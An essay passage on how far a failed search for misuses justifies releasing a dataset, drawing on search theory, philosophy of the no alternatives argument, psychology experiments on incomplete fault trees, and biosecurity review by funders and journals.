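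Stone and colleagues were more cautious about the search of the ocean surface. Aircraft and ships had looked for nearly six days before they found any debris, which seemed too long for a search that was working properly. The team therefore assumed a 0.7 chance that it had been completely ineffective for some unknown reason. The electricity researcher could make a similar allowance for her afternoon's search. The team also had a way to check the later sonar searches, which had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. Finding a few minor misuses would have given the researcher some sign that her search was working, but she found none.

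### Who did the looking

People in cryptography have long worried about this. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1998) warned that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can devise a cipher they can't break themselves, but that it is hard to devise one that nobody else can break after years of trying. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, had noticed in 1864 that almost everyone who dabbled in ciphers was convinced they could make an unbreakable one. In a later blog post, *Schneier's Law*, Schneier explained that his point was slightly different, because he meant that people treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that nobody can.

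An amateur has almost no chance of finding a flaw in his own cipher, so he learns almost nothing by failing to break it, while an expert who fails learns a good deal. Schneier therefore thought that people who vouch for a system should first show what they have broken. The equivalent test for data is whether the person vouching for a file has ever found a misuse of someone else's. Latanya Sweeney passed that test when she found the governor's medical record, but the electricity researcher had never found a misuse.

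A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, he invented an encryption scheme that he believed even intelligence agencies could not crack. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where cracking it was a simple homework exercise. His earlier confidence was evidence only that he hadn't yet met the people who knew how to crack it.

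Schneier also observed that good cryptographers have time to examine only a few of the ciphers people invent, so a cipher that has gone unbroken for years may never have been examined. Likewise, a dataset that has sat in a repository for five years without complaint may never have been checked for misuses. Cryptographers also know what a successful attack looks like, whereas someone looking for misuses has to decide what counts as one. Psychologists have measured how many possibilities people leave out when they try to list them all. There are better ways to search for misuses, but the researcher had used none of these methods.

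### The no alternatives argument

So far the calculations have assumed that she knows her detection probability and that a file either has a misuse or doesn't. Some philosophers of science have worked out a more general account of what people learn by failing to think of something, with a focus on theories that physicists cannot yet test, such as string theory. Physicists sometimes trust such a theory partly because nobody, after much effort, has come up with another that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether that failure is evidence for the theory.

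Their model uses four variables. T is the claim that a theory H agrees with all past and future observations. F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative to H and not found one. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. D is the difficulty of the problem, given the scientists' ability and resources. F has no direct bearing on T, because a theory such as string theory makes no predictions about what physicists will think of. Dawid and colleagues connect F and T through Y. If there are few alternatives, scientists are less likely to find one, and H is more likely to be right.

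They make five assumptions:

- Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have found none tells us nothing more about whether H is right.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists will find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes H more likely to be right.
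- There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives where the smaller one gives H a strictly better chance of being right and, at some level of difficulty, gives scientists a strictly better chance of finding nothing.

From these they prove that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), so the failure to find an alternative supports the theory. The proof compares every pair of possible numbers of alternatives, i and k, at every level of difficulty, j. The probability of T and F together exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by half the sum of terms of the form

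d(j) y(i) y(k) [t(i) − t(k)] [f(i, j) − f(k, j)]

Here d(j) is the probability that the difficulty is j, y(i) is the probability that there are i alternatives, t(i) is the probability that H is right if there are i alternatives, and f(i, j) is the probability that scientists find none of them if the difficulty is j. Both t and f are at least as high for the smaller of i and k as for the larger. The two brackets therefore never have opposite signs, and the last assumption ensures that at least one term is positive. The result also holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided we are not certain that there are.

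Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, adapted the proof to cases where someone has failed to find a reason to believe something. In one of their examples, a person sees no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous, so she leaves it on. Y is now the number of good arguments for a claim H, including undiscovered ones. If more good arguments exist, H is more likely to be true and the person is more likely to have found one. Given how many exist, her failure to find any has no further bearing on H. It follows that failing to find an argument for H makes H less likely.

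Concluding that data is safe to release because no one can think of a misuse is an argument from ignorance, which many writers treat as a standard example of a fallacy. Eva and Hartmann defend such arguments in certain circumstances, and cite experiments by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford in which people commonly found them acceptable.

None of these philosophers was writing about the release of data, so any faults in this application are not theirs. Let H be the claim that the electricity file has a serious misuse, let Y be the number of serious misuses it has, including those nobody has thought of, and let F be the researcher's statement that she has found none. The more misuses there are, the more likely she is to find one. H is true exactly when Y is at least one, so someone who already knew Y would learn nothing more about H from F. Eva and Hartmann's conditions therefore hold, and "I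 have found no misuse" is a reason to think that there is none.

Eva and Hartmann object to their own argument that someone who has found no reason to believe a claim has often found no reason to disbelieve it either, and so could run the argument in both directions. They accept that this seriously limits its use, but think it can still work when we should expect arguments on only one side. They quote the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who said that the case against green goblins is just that nobody has a good reason to believe in them. The same applies to misuses, because a person can point to a misuse but not to the lack of one. There may still be positive reasons to think a file safe, such as that it contains only data about rocks. A researcher who has looked for such reasons and found none should take that into account too.

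### When failure says more about the search

Dawid and colleagues warn that when scientists fail to find an alternative to a theory, their failure also supports the idea that the problem is beyond current science. It may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Whether it does depends on the probabilities we start with and on how we measure support, so Dawid and colleagues could not give a general rule.

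A researcher may think that a file of detailed location records is 80 per cent likely to have a serious misuse. She thinks her search for one is equally likely to be good or poor. If a misuse exists, a good search would find it 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 10 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance that the file is safe rises from 20 to 33 per cent, but the chance that her search is poor rises from 50 to 77 per cent. Because she already thought a misuse was likely, finding none mostly makes her doubt the search, much as the six days without debris made the analysts doubt the surface search.

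She thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the electricity file can be misused, so she expected to find no misuse. The same failure to find one therefore gives her almost no warning that her search is poor, raising the chance of that from 50 to just 52 per cent.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, said that the no alternatives argument begs the question by assuming that a theory is more likely to be right if it has fewer rivals. In his example, five of ten rival theories support a background belief. If new data rule out one of those five, the background belief becomes less likely, and the other four theories may become less likely with it, even though each now has fewer rivals.

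His objection doesn't matter if H is the claim that a serious misuse exists, because H is then linked to the number of misuses by definition. It matters more if H is the claim that somebody will get hurt, because a file with one misuse that any burglar could manage may be more dangerous than a file with five that each need a laboratory.

Dawid and colleagues assume that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent. This also looks doubtful for data, since a rich file probably has more misuses and is harder to search. But their argument may not need this assumption, because *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version without it.

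Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the proof cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field. Menon's worry seems well founded for the electricity file, where the casual search lowered the estimated risk only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. Nobody has a record of successful misuse searches that could answer his worry.

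Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, objected in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that "no alternative" usually means no alternative that is equally well developed and meets all the requirements scientists have already chosen. In his view, the claim only restates earlier judgements, and repeating it strengthens a consensus without testing it. He thinks scientists should develop more alternatives.

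The phrase "no serious misuse" can hide earlier judgements in the same way. The electricity researcher may have looked only for ways to identify a household, or may have decided at the start that burglary was too unlikely to count. Once the phrase appears in the file's documentation, other people have less reason to look for misuses themselves.

### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers have also argued from the history of science that experts are bad at this kind of search. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford noticed that scientists could repeatedly think of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence, and that later scientists found radically different theories that fitted it just as well. His examples include the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to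 the present. He argued that earlier scientists had never thought of the later theories, rather than considering and rejecting them. He concluded that today's theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of.

Whole professions can miss such things for generations, so one person can easily miss a misuse in an afternoon. However, many misuses are far easier to think of than Newton's mechanics, and a police officer could have named the burglary risk at once. We also can't use the known cases of data misuse to estimate how likely researchers are to spot one, because those who did so in time, and withheld a file or published it in less detail, leave little trace.

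Some critics of Stanford reply that individual scientists can fail to think of an alternative theory without science as a whole failing. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, examined two answers to this criticism and found both lacking. If the criticism holds, it may support confidence in the theories of physics, but it gives less reassurance to a researcher who has looked for misuses alone.

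Dellsén replies to Stanford by asking which theories are likely to have undiscovered rivals. He suggests four signs that scientists would have found a rival if one existed: the subject is not too alien to everyday ways of thinking, the scientists are willing to consider alternatives, they are numerous and skilled, and they have had a long time to look.

The electricity researcher does well only on the first of these, since most people understand how a household works. She hopes to publish, so she has a reason not to look too hard for misuses. She worked alone, had no experience of searching for them and spent only one afternoon on it.

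### Does this condemn every dataset?

Researchers can still release some data even though nobody can rule out a misuse that nobody has thought of. A search that finds no misuse is weak evidence that a file is safe, and it never makes a serious misuse more likely than it seemed before. If a file of soil measurements had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious misuse, for example, that chance might fall to 0.08 per cent after a casual search finds nothing. The reduction is small, but the chance was already low.

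Many philosophers give a similar answer to people who doubt scientific theories merely because an unknown rival might exist. The encyclopedia quotes Philip Kitcher's demand to "give us a rival explanation" before he will consider whether it threatens his confidence. Likewise, the objection that the soil data might have an unimagined misuse applies equally to every other file. The comparison is limited, though, because researchers cannot take back a released file the way scientists can abandon a theory when a better one turns up.

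The starting probability, or prior, matters a great deal when the search is weak. The location records that were 80 per cent likely to have a serious misuse are still 76 per cent likely to have one after a search with a detection probability of 20 per cent. A search with a detection probability of 90 per cent would lower that to 29 per cent, which is still worrying. If two people put the risk from the electricity file at 1 per cent and 30 per cent, a casual search leaves them at 0.8 and about 26 per cent, so they still disagree almost as much. A thorough search would leave them at 0.1 and 4 per cent.

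A prior can come from the record of similar cases. Stone and colleagues based one of their starting maps on nine earlier accidents in which an airliner went out of control at cruising height. All nine aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. They gave that map only 35 per cent of the weight, the same as a map that treated every spot within range as equally likely.

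Dawid and colleagues similarly suggest looking at how earlier theories in the same research programme turned out. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) argues that a failure to find alternatives can be significant evidence when combined with a good track record. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes the stricter view that the no alternatives argument needs support from at least one other argument of this kind. For the electricity researcher, the track record would be what happened after earlier releases of household readings that someone had checked for possible misuses and cleared.

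Nobody has compiled such a record, but she can still estimate how likely her file is to be misused compared with others. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten known misuses involve files about people, but only one in five released files is about people. If misuse is equally likely to be discovered for both kinds of file, a file about people is 36 times as likely to have been misused as any other, whatever the true number of misuses. She could make the same comparison for files with long series of readings, or for files that cover small areas. Some kinds of harm are harder to notice than others, so misuse will not always be equally likely to be discovered. Even so, the comparison is a better guide than a general feeling that electricity readings are harmless.

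She should also write down the prior before she starts looking, or she may count her failure to find a misuse twice. Having found nothing, she might decide that the file was never very risky, lower the prior from 10 per cent to 5, and then reduce it again for the same failed search. She would end up at about 4 per cent instead of 8.2 from the same evidence.

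## Do people notice what they have left off the list?

The electricity researcher can write down her prior, but to revise it she also needs to know how good her search was. The simplest way to judge the search is to ask herself how much she might have missed. Psychologists have tested how well people can do this, mostly with everyday problems where the experimenters could work out what was missing. People usually thought their lists were far more complete than they were.

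### The car that won't start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known test in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to work out how something could go wrong. The tree starts with a failure, here a car that won't start, and divides the possible causes into branches.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) asked college students to think of 100 occasions when a car's failure to start delays a trip, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. The instructions warned every group that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

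If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added the whole share of those branches to "all other problems". The table gives their average estimates.

| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief missing (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
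| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" needed to match the full tree | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree blamed 39 delays on the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. When those branches were missing, another group put only about 6 of the 39 under "all other problems" and assigned the rest to the battery, fuel and engine. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches did a little better, moving about 15 of 53 delays. The benchmark was other students' estimates, not the true frequencies of car trouble, so the experiment measured inconsistency between groups rather than error about cars.

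In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This matters more for a decision about data, because it suggests that a person who leaves out causes of harm may underestimate the total risk, as well as misjudge how much each cause contributes to it.

The team repeated the experiment with garage mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and put 6.0 delays under "all other problems". Sixteen saw the tree without the starting system, ignition system or mischief. They put 21.5 there, but needed 44.1 to match the first group. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics "almost as insensitive as lay persons". That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing delays to that category and the students only 16 per cent, though with so few mechanics the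 difference may be due to chance.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported in 1988 that professional managers also gave missing causes too little weight, and they tested whether having people generate more causes would help. In 1994 Russo and Kolzow examined why people make this mistake, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People might not think of causes that are missing from the page, which psychologists call a problem of availability. They might also be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see. Or they might trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, which would be sensible.

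Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Separately, they asked people to list causes and to sort causes into categories. Trust in the tree explained none of the mistake. People made it mainly because the missing causes did not come to mind, and unclear categories made it worse. Trust in someone else's list could hardly explain the electricity researcher's mistake, since she was judging her own.

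### Lists that people write themselves

With funding from the US Office of Naval Research, Charles Gettys and his team at the University of Oklahoma studied people who had to write the list from scratch. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarised the first three years of the programme.

In one task, participants learned which courses a student had taken, then listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The university's 166,858 enrolment records supplied the true probabilities. Participants could ignore any subject with less than a 2 per cent chance, so a perfect list would have included the student's actual subject about 90 per cent of the time. Undergraduates' lists included it 48 per cent of the time, and those of professional curriculum advisers, who knew the usual courses for each subject, 51 per cent.

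Tom Mehle, a member of the team, gave written descriptions of faulty cars to mechanics and to undergraduates who knew something about cars. The mechanics suggested an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. Together the participants suggested an average of 17.8 causes per problem, so the average person thought of about 19 per cent of them. Mehle estimated that 21.5 causes were possible, which would reduce that share to about 16 per cent. He couldn't tell how likely the missing causes were, and some may have been far-fetched.

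Mehle also asked how likely each list was to contain the true cause. If everyone's answers had been right, the probabilities of all the causes in the pooled list would have added up to 5.04, but the total cannot exceed 1.

The team later turned from explanations to actions. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes a study in which students acted as representatives on a committee trying to solve the campus parking shortage. They had no time limit and made 11 suggestions each on average. The researchers pooled the suggestions and had people rate them. By those ratings, the average student had thought of two or three of at least 25 good ideas. Only 7 per cent suggested the highest-rated idea, which was to improve the trolley and local transit services. Most thought of a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time.

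In a follow-up study, paying students up to a dollar for each good idea made almost no difference. When asked how many good ideas they had missed, the students typically said about three. They therefore believed they had found roughly half of the good ideas, when they had found about a tenth.

Gettys compared this to high blood pressure, which patients may have without knowing it. His explanation was that people judge how complete a list is by trying to think of more items. If they can't recall the missing items, the list stays short and also looks finished to them. If he is right, the electricity researcher was confident after her afternoon because burglary had not come to mind.

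The subject-guessing task gave some support to this explanation. When the experimenters supplied a list of possible subjects, people put too little probability on the answer being a subject not on the list. They were less overconfident if the experimenters first showed them examples of other subjects or asked them to think of some, much as Dubé-Rioux and Russo had asked people to generate causes. People who wrote their own list were even more overconfident than people who received one, perhaps because they had already run out of ideas.

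Talking with other people did not always help much. In another study with the same task, one person working alone listed the right subject 34 per cent of the time, and four people talking together did so 43 per cent of the time. Combining the lists of four people working alone would have raised the figure to 54 per cent. A researcher who wants her colleagues' ideas should therefore probably collect them separately before any meeting.

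### What steers the search

People also tend to think of possibilities similar to the first one they considered. Gettys's team described an unknown place that had unusual smells, opened only during business hours and where visitors stayed only briefly. When the experimenters first suggested a bakery, people tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, and when they suggested a dump, people thought more often of chemical plants and sewage works. The bias almost disappeared among those who thought of a place that fitted the facts for a different reason.

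A researcher who assumes that misuse means identifying someone may likewise think of several ways to identify a household and stop there, overlooking burglary, which doesn't require knowing anyone's name.

General hints were more useful than specific examples. After students working on the parking problem said they had no more ideas, the team gave some of them a general strategy, such as finding more parking without building any, and others a specific example of a strategy, such as painting the lines closer together. The general strategies led to 3.4 further ideas on average, and the specific examples to 1.3. Stories like the fitness map may therefore help researchers less than a broad question about who might want to know when people are at home.

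Most of this work was on explaining facts or solving problems. Gettys acknowledged that his team had paid much less attention to how people predict the results of an action, which is closest to what the electricity researcher was trying to do. In one study of prediction, people wrote a story explaining why a car dealership would succeed or fail, because of either the owner's personality or the economy. When they then wrote other possible futures for the business, they kept relying on the same factor, though they predicted about as many successes and failures as before. The electricity researcher had spent months explaining how her readings would help engineers manage the grid. She might imagine harms as readily as anyone else but look for them mainly in the grid.

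The Oklahoma studies did find some people who produced nearly complete lists. On a problem about housing a penniless friend, graduate students thought of 5.0 of the six broad types of solution, compared with 3.2 for undergraduates. The graduate students did about as well on a problem in their own field, so Gettys credited their skill at thinking of many different ideas, which he measured by asking for unusual uses of things like coat hangers. This is encouraging for scientists, who have been through a similar selection. However, Gettys thought such people made up only the top few per cent of the population. He also noted that nearly all his results came from one laboratory and invited sceptics to repeat them.

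### When people expect too much harm

Two more recent experiments found the opposite mistake. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, Clark, Graso, Redstone and Tetlock (2023) published their hypotheses and methods in advance and studied a total of 1,865 American adults. Participants consistently overestimated how many other people would react harmfully to controversial findings and underestimated how many would react helpfully.

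*Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), describes the first study, in which 983 people read excerpts from real papers and one invented paper. The excerpts reported, among other findings, that children with same-sex parents are no worse off than other children and that women gain more from male mentors than from female ones. A third of the participants said which of ten responses they would support, ranging from funding more research to actions that would hold women back. The others estimated what percentage of American adults would support each response.

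The second study, with 882 people, tested whether participants meant what they said. Those giving their own views chose causes for the researchers to support, knowing that each cause chosen by a majority would receive $100. The five people with the most accurate estimates of others' views would each win a $100 gift card. The results largely matched those of the first study. In both, people correctly expected more support for helpful responses than for harmful ones, but they overestimated support for the harmful ones.

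People who overestimated harm were also more likely to favour censoring research, and a scientist with the same bias might censor herself. Clark told APS that intuitions about harm may be untrustworthy and could lead to "the unnecessary suppression of science". She said some journals now consider possible harm when deciding what to publish. Her participants were members of the public, though, and she hoped to study whether editors and reviewers also overestimate harm.

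The comparison relies on people reporting their own views honestly. Some may have hidden their support for discrimination, which would make other people's estimates look less accurate than they were. The donations gave participants a reason to be honest, but one answer among hundreds had little effect on where the money went.

A bigger difficulty for the electricity researcher is that the study measured how common a reaction would be among the public. Burglars are rare, and even if she correctly estimated how many people would approve of burglary, she would learn almost nothing about whether a burglar will open her file.

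### Why both findings can be true

Clark and her colleagues told their participants which harmful reactions to consider, whereas the students with the short fault trees misjudged causes that nobody had mentioned to them. Those students gave too much weight to the causes they were shown and too little to the rest. Students who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches blamed them for 86 delays in 100, while students with the full tree blamed the same three for 53. People could make the same mistake with harms, giving too much weight to one that somebody has named and too little to the others.

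Availability can explain both mistakes, because people tend to think something is common if they can easily remember or imagine it. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones, and exaggerate how often some specific causes kill. People thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. Homicides appear in newspapers far more often, which may make them easier to remember.

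Talking about a remote danger can have the same effect. Slovic and colleagues recount how scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote risk of contamination by new organisms. The public at first praised their sense of responsibility. As the debate went on, people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists came under attack. Leaders in the field soon regretted mentioning the dangers.

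*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the 1978 paper, reported that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two branches. A researcher who lists "stalking", "harassment" and "tracking a former partner" separately may therefore worry more than one who writes "stalking" to cover all three.

The students' percentages had to add up to 100, so giving too much to one branch meant giving too little to another. Estimates of the harms from a dataset have no fixed total, so the overall estimate can be too high or too low. It depends partly on the residual risk, the share of the total risk that comes from harms nobody has listed.

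Suppose a police officer has told the electricity researcher about burglary. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the true chance of burglary is 1 per cent and the true chance of any other serious misuse is 4 per cent. With burglary vividly in mind, she might put it at 3 per cent and everything else at 1 per cent. Her total of 4 per cent would be close to the true 5 per cent, but she might then concentrate on burglary, perhaps by releasing the readings a year late, when the families are home from their holidays. The delay would not stop an insurer from searching the readings for signs of illness.

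A researcher could greatly overestimate the total risk of releasing soil measurements. Someone might suggest that thieves could use them to find valuable minerals. If the true chance of that were 0.01 per cent, the researcher put it at 0.5 per cent, and there were almost no other misuses to overlook, she would overestimate the risk by a factor of about fifty. Thinking of more possible harms makes people less likely to ignore what is missing from the list, but it also gives them more harms to exaggerate. A long list of misuses is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that a file is dangerous.

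### How far misuse resembles a broken car

A car has a limited number of parts, and mechanics have seen most of them fail many times. The researchers in the fault-tree experiment had a complete enough tree to compare the short ones with. Nobody has a full tree of the ways household electricity readings can be misused, and someone may invent a new misuse after the data are released.

People who misuse data can also choose a method because nobody has guarded against it. Overlooking a way to exploit a dataset may therefore leave it open to that misuse, whereas leaving the fuel system off a diagram does not make fuel systems fail more often. Only the fault tree's mischief branch involved a person deliberately causing trouble.

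The difference can also make misuse less likely than a long list suggests. A battery can go flat without anyone wanting it to, but most of the worrying uses of the electricity file need somebody with a motive, enough skill and no easier way to get what they want. A burglar looking for an empty house, for example, can already check for an overflowing letterbox.

The share of causes that people missed in these experiments can't simply be applied to misuses. The mechanics and students in Mehle's study each thought of about 19 per cent of the causes their group found, close to the invented 20 per cent detection probability for a casual search. But finding a fifth of the possible causes is different from having a one-in-five chance of finding the one that matters. People often think of the likeliest answers first, which helps explain how subjects' short lists could still contain the right one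 about half the time. A serious misuse may be less obvious, and the researcher's chance of finding it would then be lower. To measure that chance, experimenters would have to give researchers datasets with misuses the experimenters already knew, and count how often the researchers found them.

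## How do researchers check for misuse, and what do the checks miss?

Universities, funders and journals check for misuse mostly with lists and short forms, but nobody seems to have tested whether researchers can spot misuses planted in datasets. Biology has far more of these checks than most sciences, and so the longest record of what they catch, although the electricity researcher would never have to complete one of the biology checks.

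### Lists of dangerous experiments

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US National Academies proposed that biologists review certain experiments for security risks before starting them. Their report named seven categories of experiments, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to treatment or help it spread more easily. Funders and governments in several countries then adopted similar reviews, according to Brian Rappert's *Why has There Not been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014).

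The Netherlands Biosecurity Office turned such lists into a free web tool for people who work with microorganisms. Vennis, Schaap and colleagues took its questions from about twenty published guides, as they describe in *Dual-Use Quickscan* (2021). A researcher answers fifteen questions with yes, no or unknown. Eleven concern the organism, for example whether the work could increase its resistance to drugs. The other four are more open, and cover whether others could use the knowledge maliciously and whether misuse could harm nature, the economy or society.

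The tool gives examples from the literature, but a researcher who answers "no" to an open question is relying on her own search. If she answers "no" to all fifteen questions, the result is that dual-use potential is unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". She should discuss any "yes" or "unknown" with her institution's biosafety adviser, but a harm she overlooks produces a "no", so it is the least likely to be reviewed. For security reasons the office stores none of the answers, so it can't count how often the tool misses something.

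In the United States, an executive order of May 2025 halted federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. The US government describes the policy that followed in July 2026 as a move from lists to risk, though it still relies on a list of dangerous outcomes. The older rules on research of concern covered 15 named agents and toxins. The new policy covers any biological agent, but only if the research might lead to one of seven outcomes, most of which match categories that the National Academies named two decades earlier.

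Before applying for federal money, a researcher must now state in writing whether the proposed work meets the definitions. If it might, a committee at her institution assesses the risks and benefits, and a single national body, which includes specialists in law enforcement, cybersecurity and ethics, advises the funder. Work that fully meets the definition gets no federal money. The national body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year. This improves on most checks, because any danger a researcher overlooks will be among the "no" answers.

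Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous research they had not anticipated can lose federal funding for up to five years. The penalty gives them reason to search harder, but also to answer "maybe" about everything, which reviewers have limited time to assess.

Critics think the policy already covers too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which said the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove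 either too loose or too strict in practice. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and paused work stays paused until the guidance and the national body are in place.

The policy barely addresses data. It prohibits purely computational research only if a country or organisation of concern is involved, and it suggests only that journals "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. Yet Smith and Sandbrink (2022) argue in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that some large biological datasets, valuable for designing vaccines, could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Better computational methods increase that risk for datasets already in public repositories.

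### How often journals find anything

Journals are usually the last to check. The editors who proposed security review in 2003 agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that the group wanted editors to remove dangerous information and make sure that papers contained enough detail for others to verify them. These aims conflict when readers need the dangerous information to repeat the work.

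Journals and funders have rarely flagged work for possible misuse, according to counts collected by Rappert. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after the 2003 agreement, three went to extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions and identified 28 as having dual-use potential, but rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust flagged three grant applications by the end of 2006 and two between 2009 and early 2014, and refused none on security grounds.

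The microbiology society's screening, described in *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023), is fairly thorough. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words, including the names of agents that the US government regulates, and people check it against a set of questions about possible misuse. The editor-in-chief reads any flagged manuscript and can refer it to a committee that includes current and former government biosecurity advisers. As of February 2023, the society's 16 journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial.

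David Resnik and colleagues at a US government institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had reviewed some without having heard the term "dual use".

These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them. One way to tell is to have someone else check similar material. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology papers, posted on the preprint server bioRxiv before peer review, for terms from official lists. That left 2,361 papers. A language model then screened the most recent 1,000 and flagged 232, including 114 that met at least one of the criteria for dual-use research of concern.

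If the same share held for the rest of the shortlist, about 270 of the 52,713 papers would meet those criteria, or one in 200. The Nature journals had flagged about one in 2,600. The comparison is rough, because the papers come from different decades and the model scored only eight of its 17 criteria consistently enough even for exploratory conclusions. A flag also doesn't show whether anyone could use the paper to do harm. Still, the gap suggests that the number of flagged papers depends heavily on who is checking and how strict their criteria are.

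Sharma and colleagues also had the model score 500 randomly chosen papers that their word search had discarded, and it found almost nothing in them. This is some evidence that the word search missed little. But the model scored those papers by the same criteria, so a paper that was dangerous in a new way would also have scored close to zero.

Rappert gives several reasons why formal reviews find so little. Reviewers examine one paper at a time, and most papers add a small step to published work, so a reviewer can nearly always say the danger was there before. Reviews also depend on scientists noticing the danger in their own work, but several surveys suggest that few scientists think about misuse. Reviewers seldom know what would-be attackers want or can do, and they tend to assume that research will bring benefits while demanding evidence for any risk.

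Scientists may also change or withhold work before any formal review, and a count of rejected papers would not include these decisions. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six said they had changed some part of their work because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to reply. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of a highly poisonous toxin consulted government agencies and, with the journal's agreement, published without its genetic sequence, which they intended to hold back until a treatment existed.

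A researcher rejected by a strict journal can also publish elsewhere. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68 per cent of preprint servers did some screening before posting a paper, so about a third did none. *Governance of dual-use research*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), reports that publishers and editors who met at WHO in September 2025 raised the same problem, along with their differing definitions of dual-use research.

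### The bird flu papers

The best-known test of journal review came in late 2011, when the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus without certain details, to make misuse harder. The papers, from teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, examined how the virus might become able to spread through the air between mammals.

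The recommendation caused a long argument about scientific freedom and security. Forty flu researchers announced a pause in such work, which lasted a year. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting at which experts heard nonpublic information and concluded that the journals should eventually publish the papers in full. The advisory board met again in late March and reversed its decision, voting to support publication of revised versions of both papers. The vote on one of them was 12 to 6.

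Rappert reports that the board said it changed its mind because new information had made the papers seem less likely to immediately help anyone cause harm, and had made their benefits to public health look greater. One member was unconvinced and complained in a leaked letter that the board had been looking for "how to get us out of this difficult situation" more than weighing risks and benefits. The board said it had followed its own 2007 framework, but Rappert points out that the framework set out who should review research and when, but not how to weigh a possible harm against a possible benefit.

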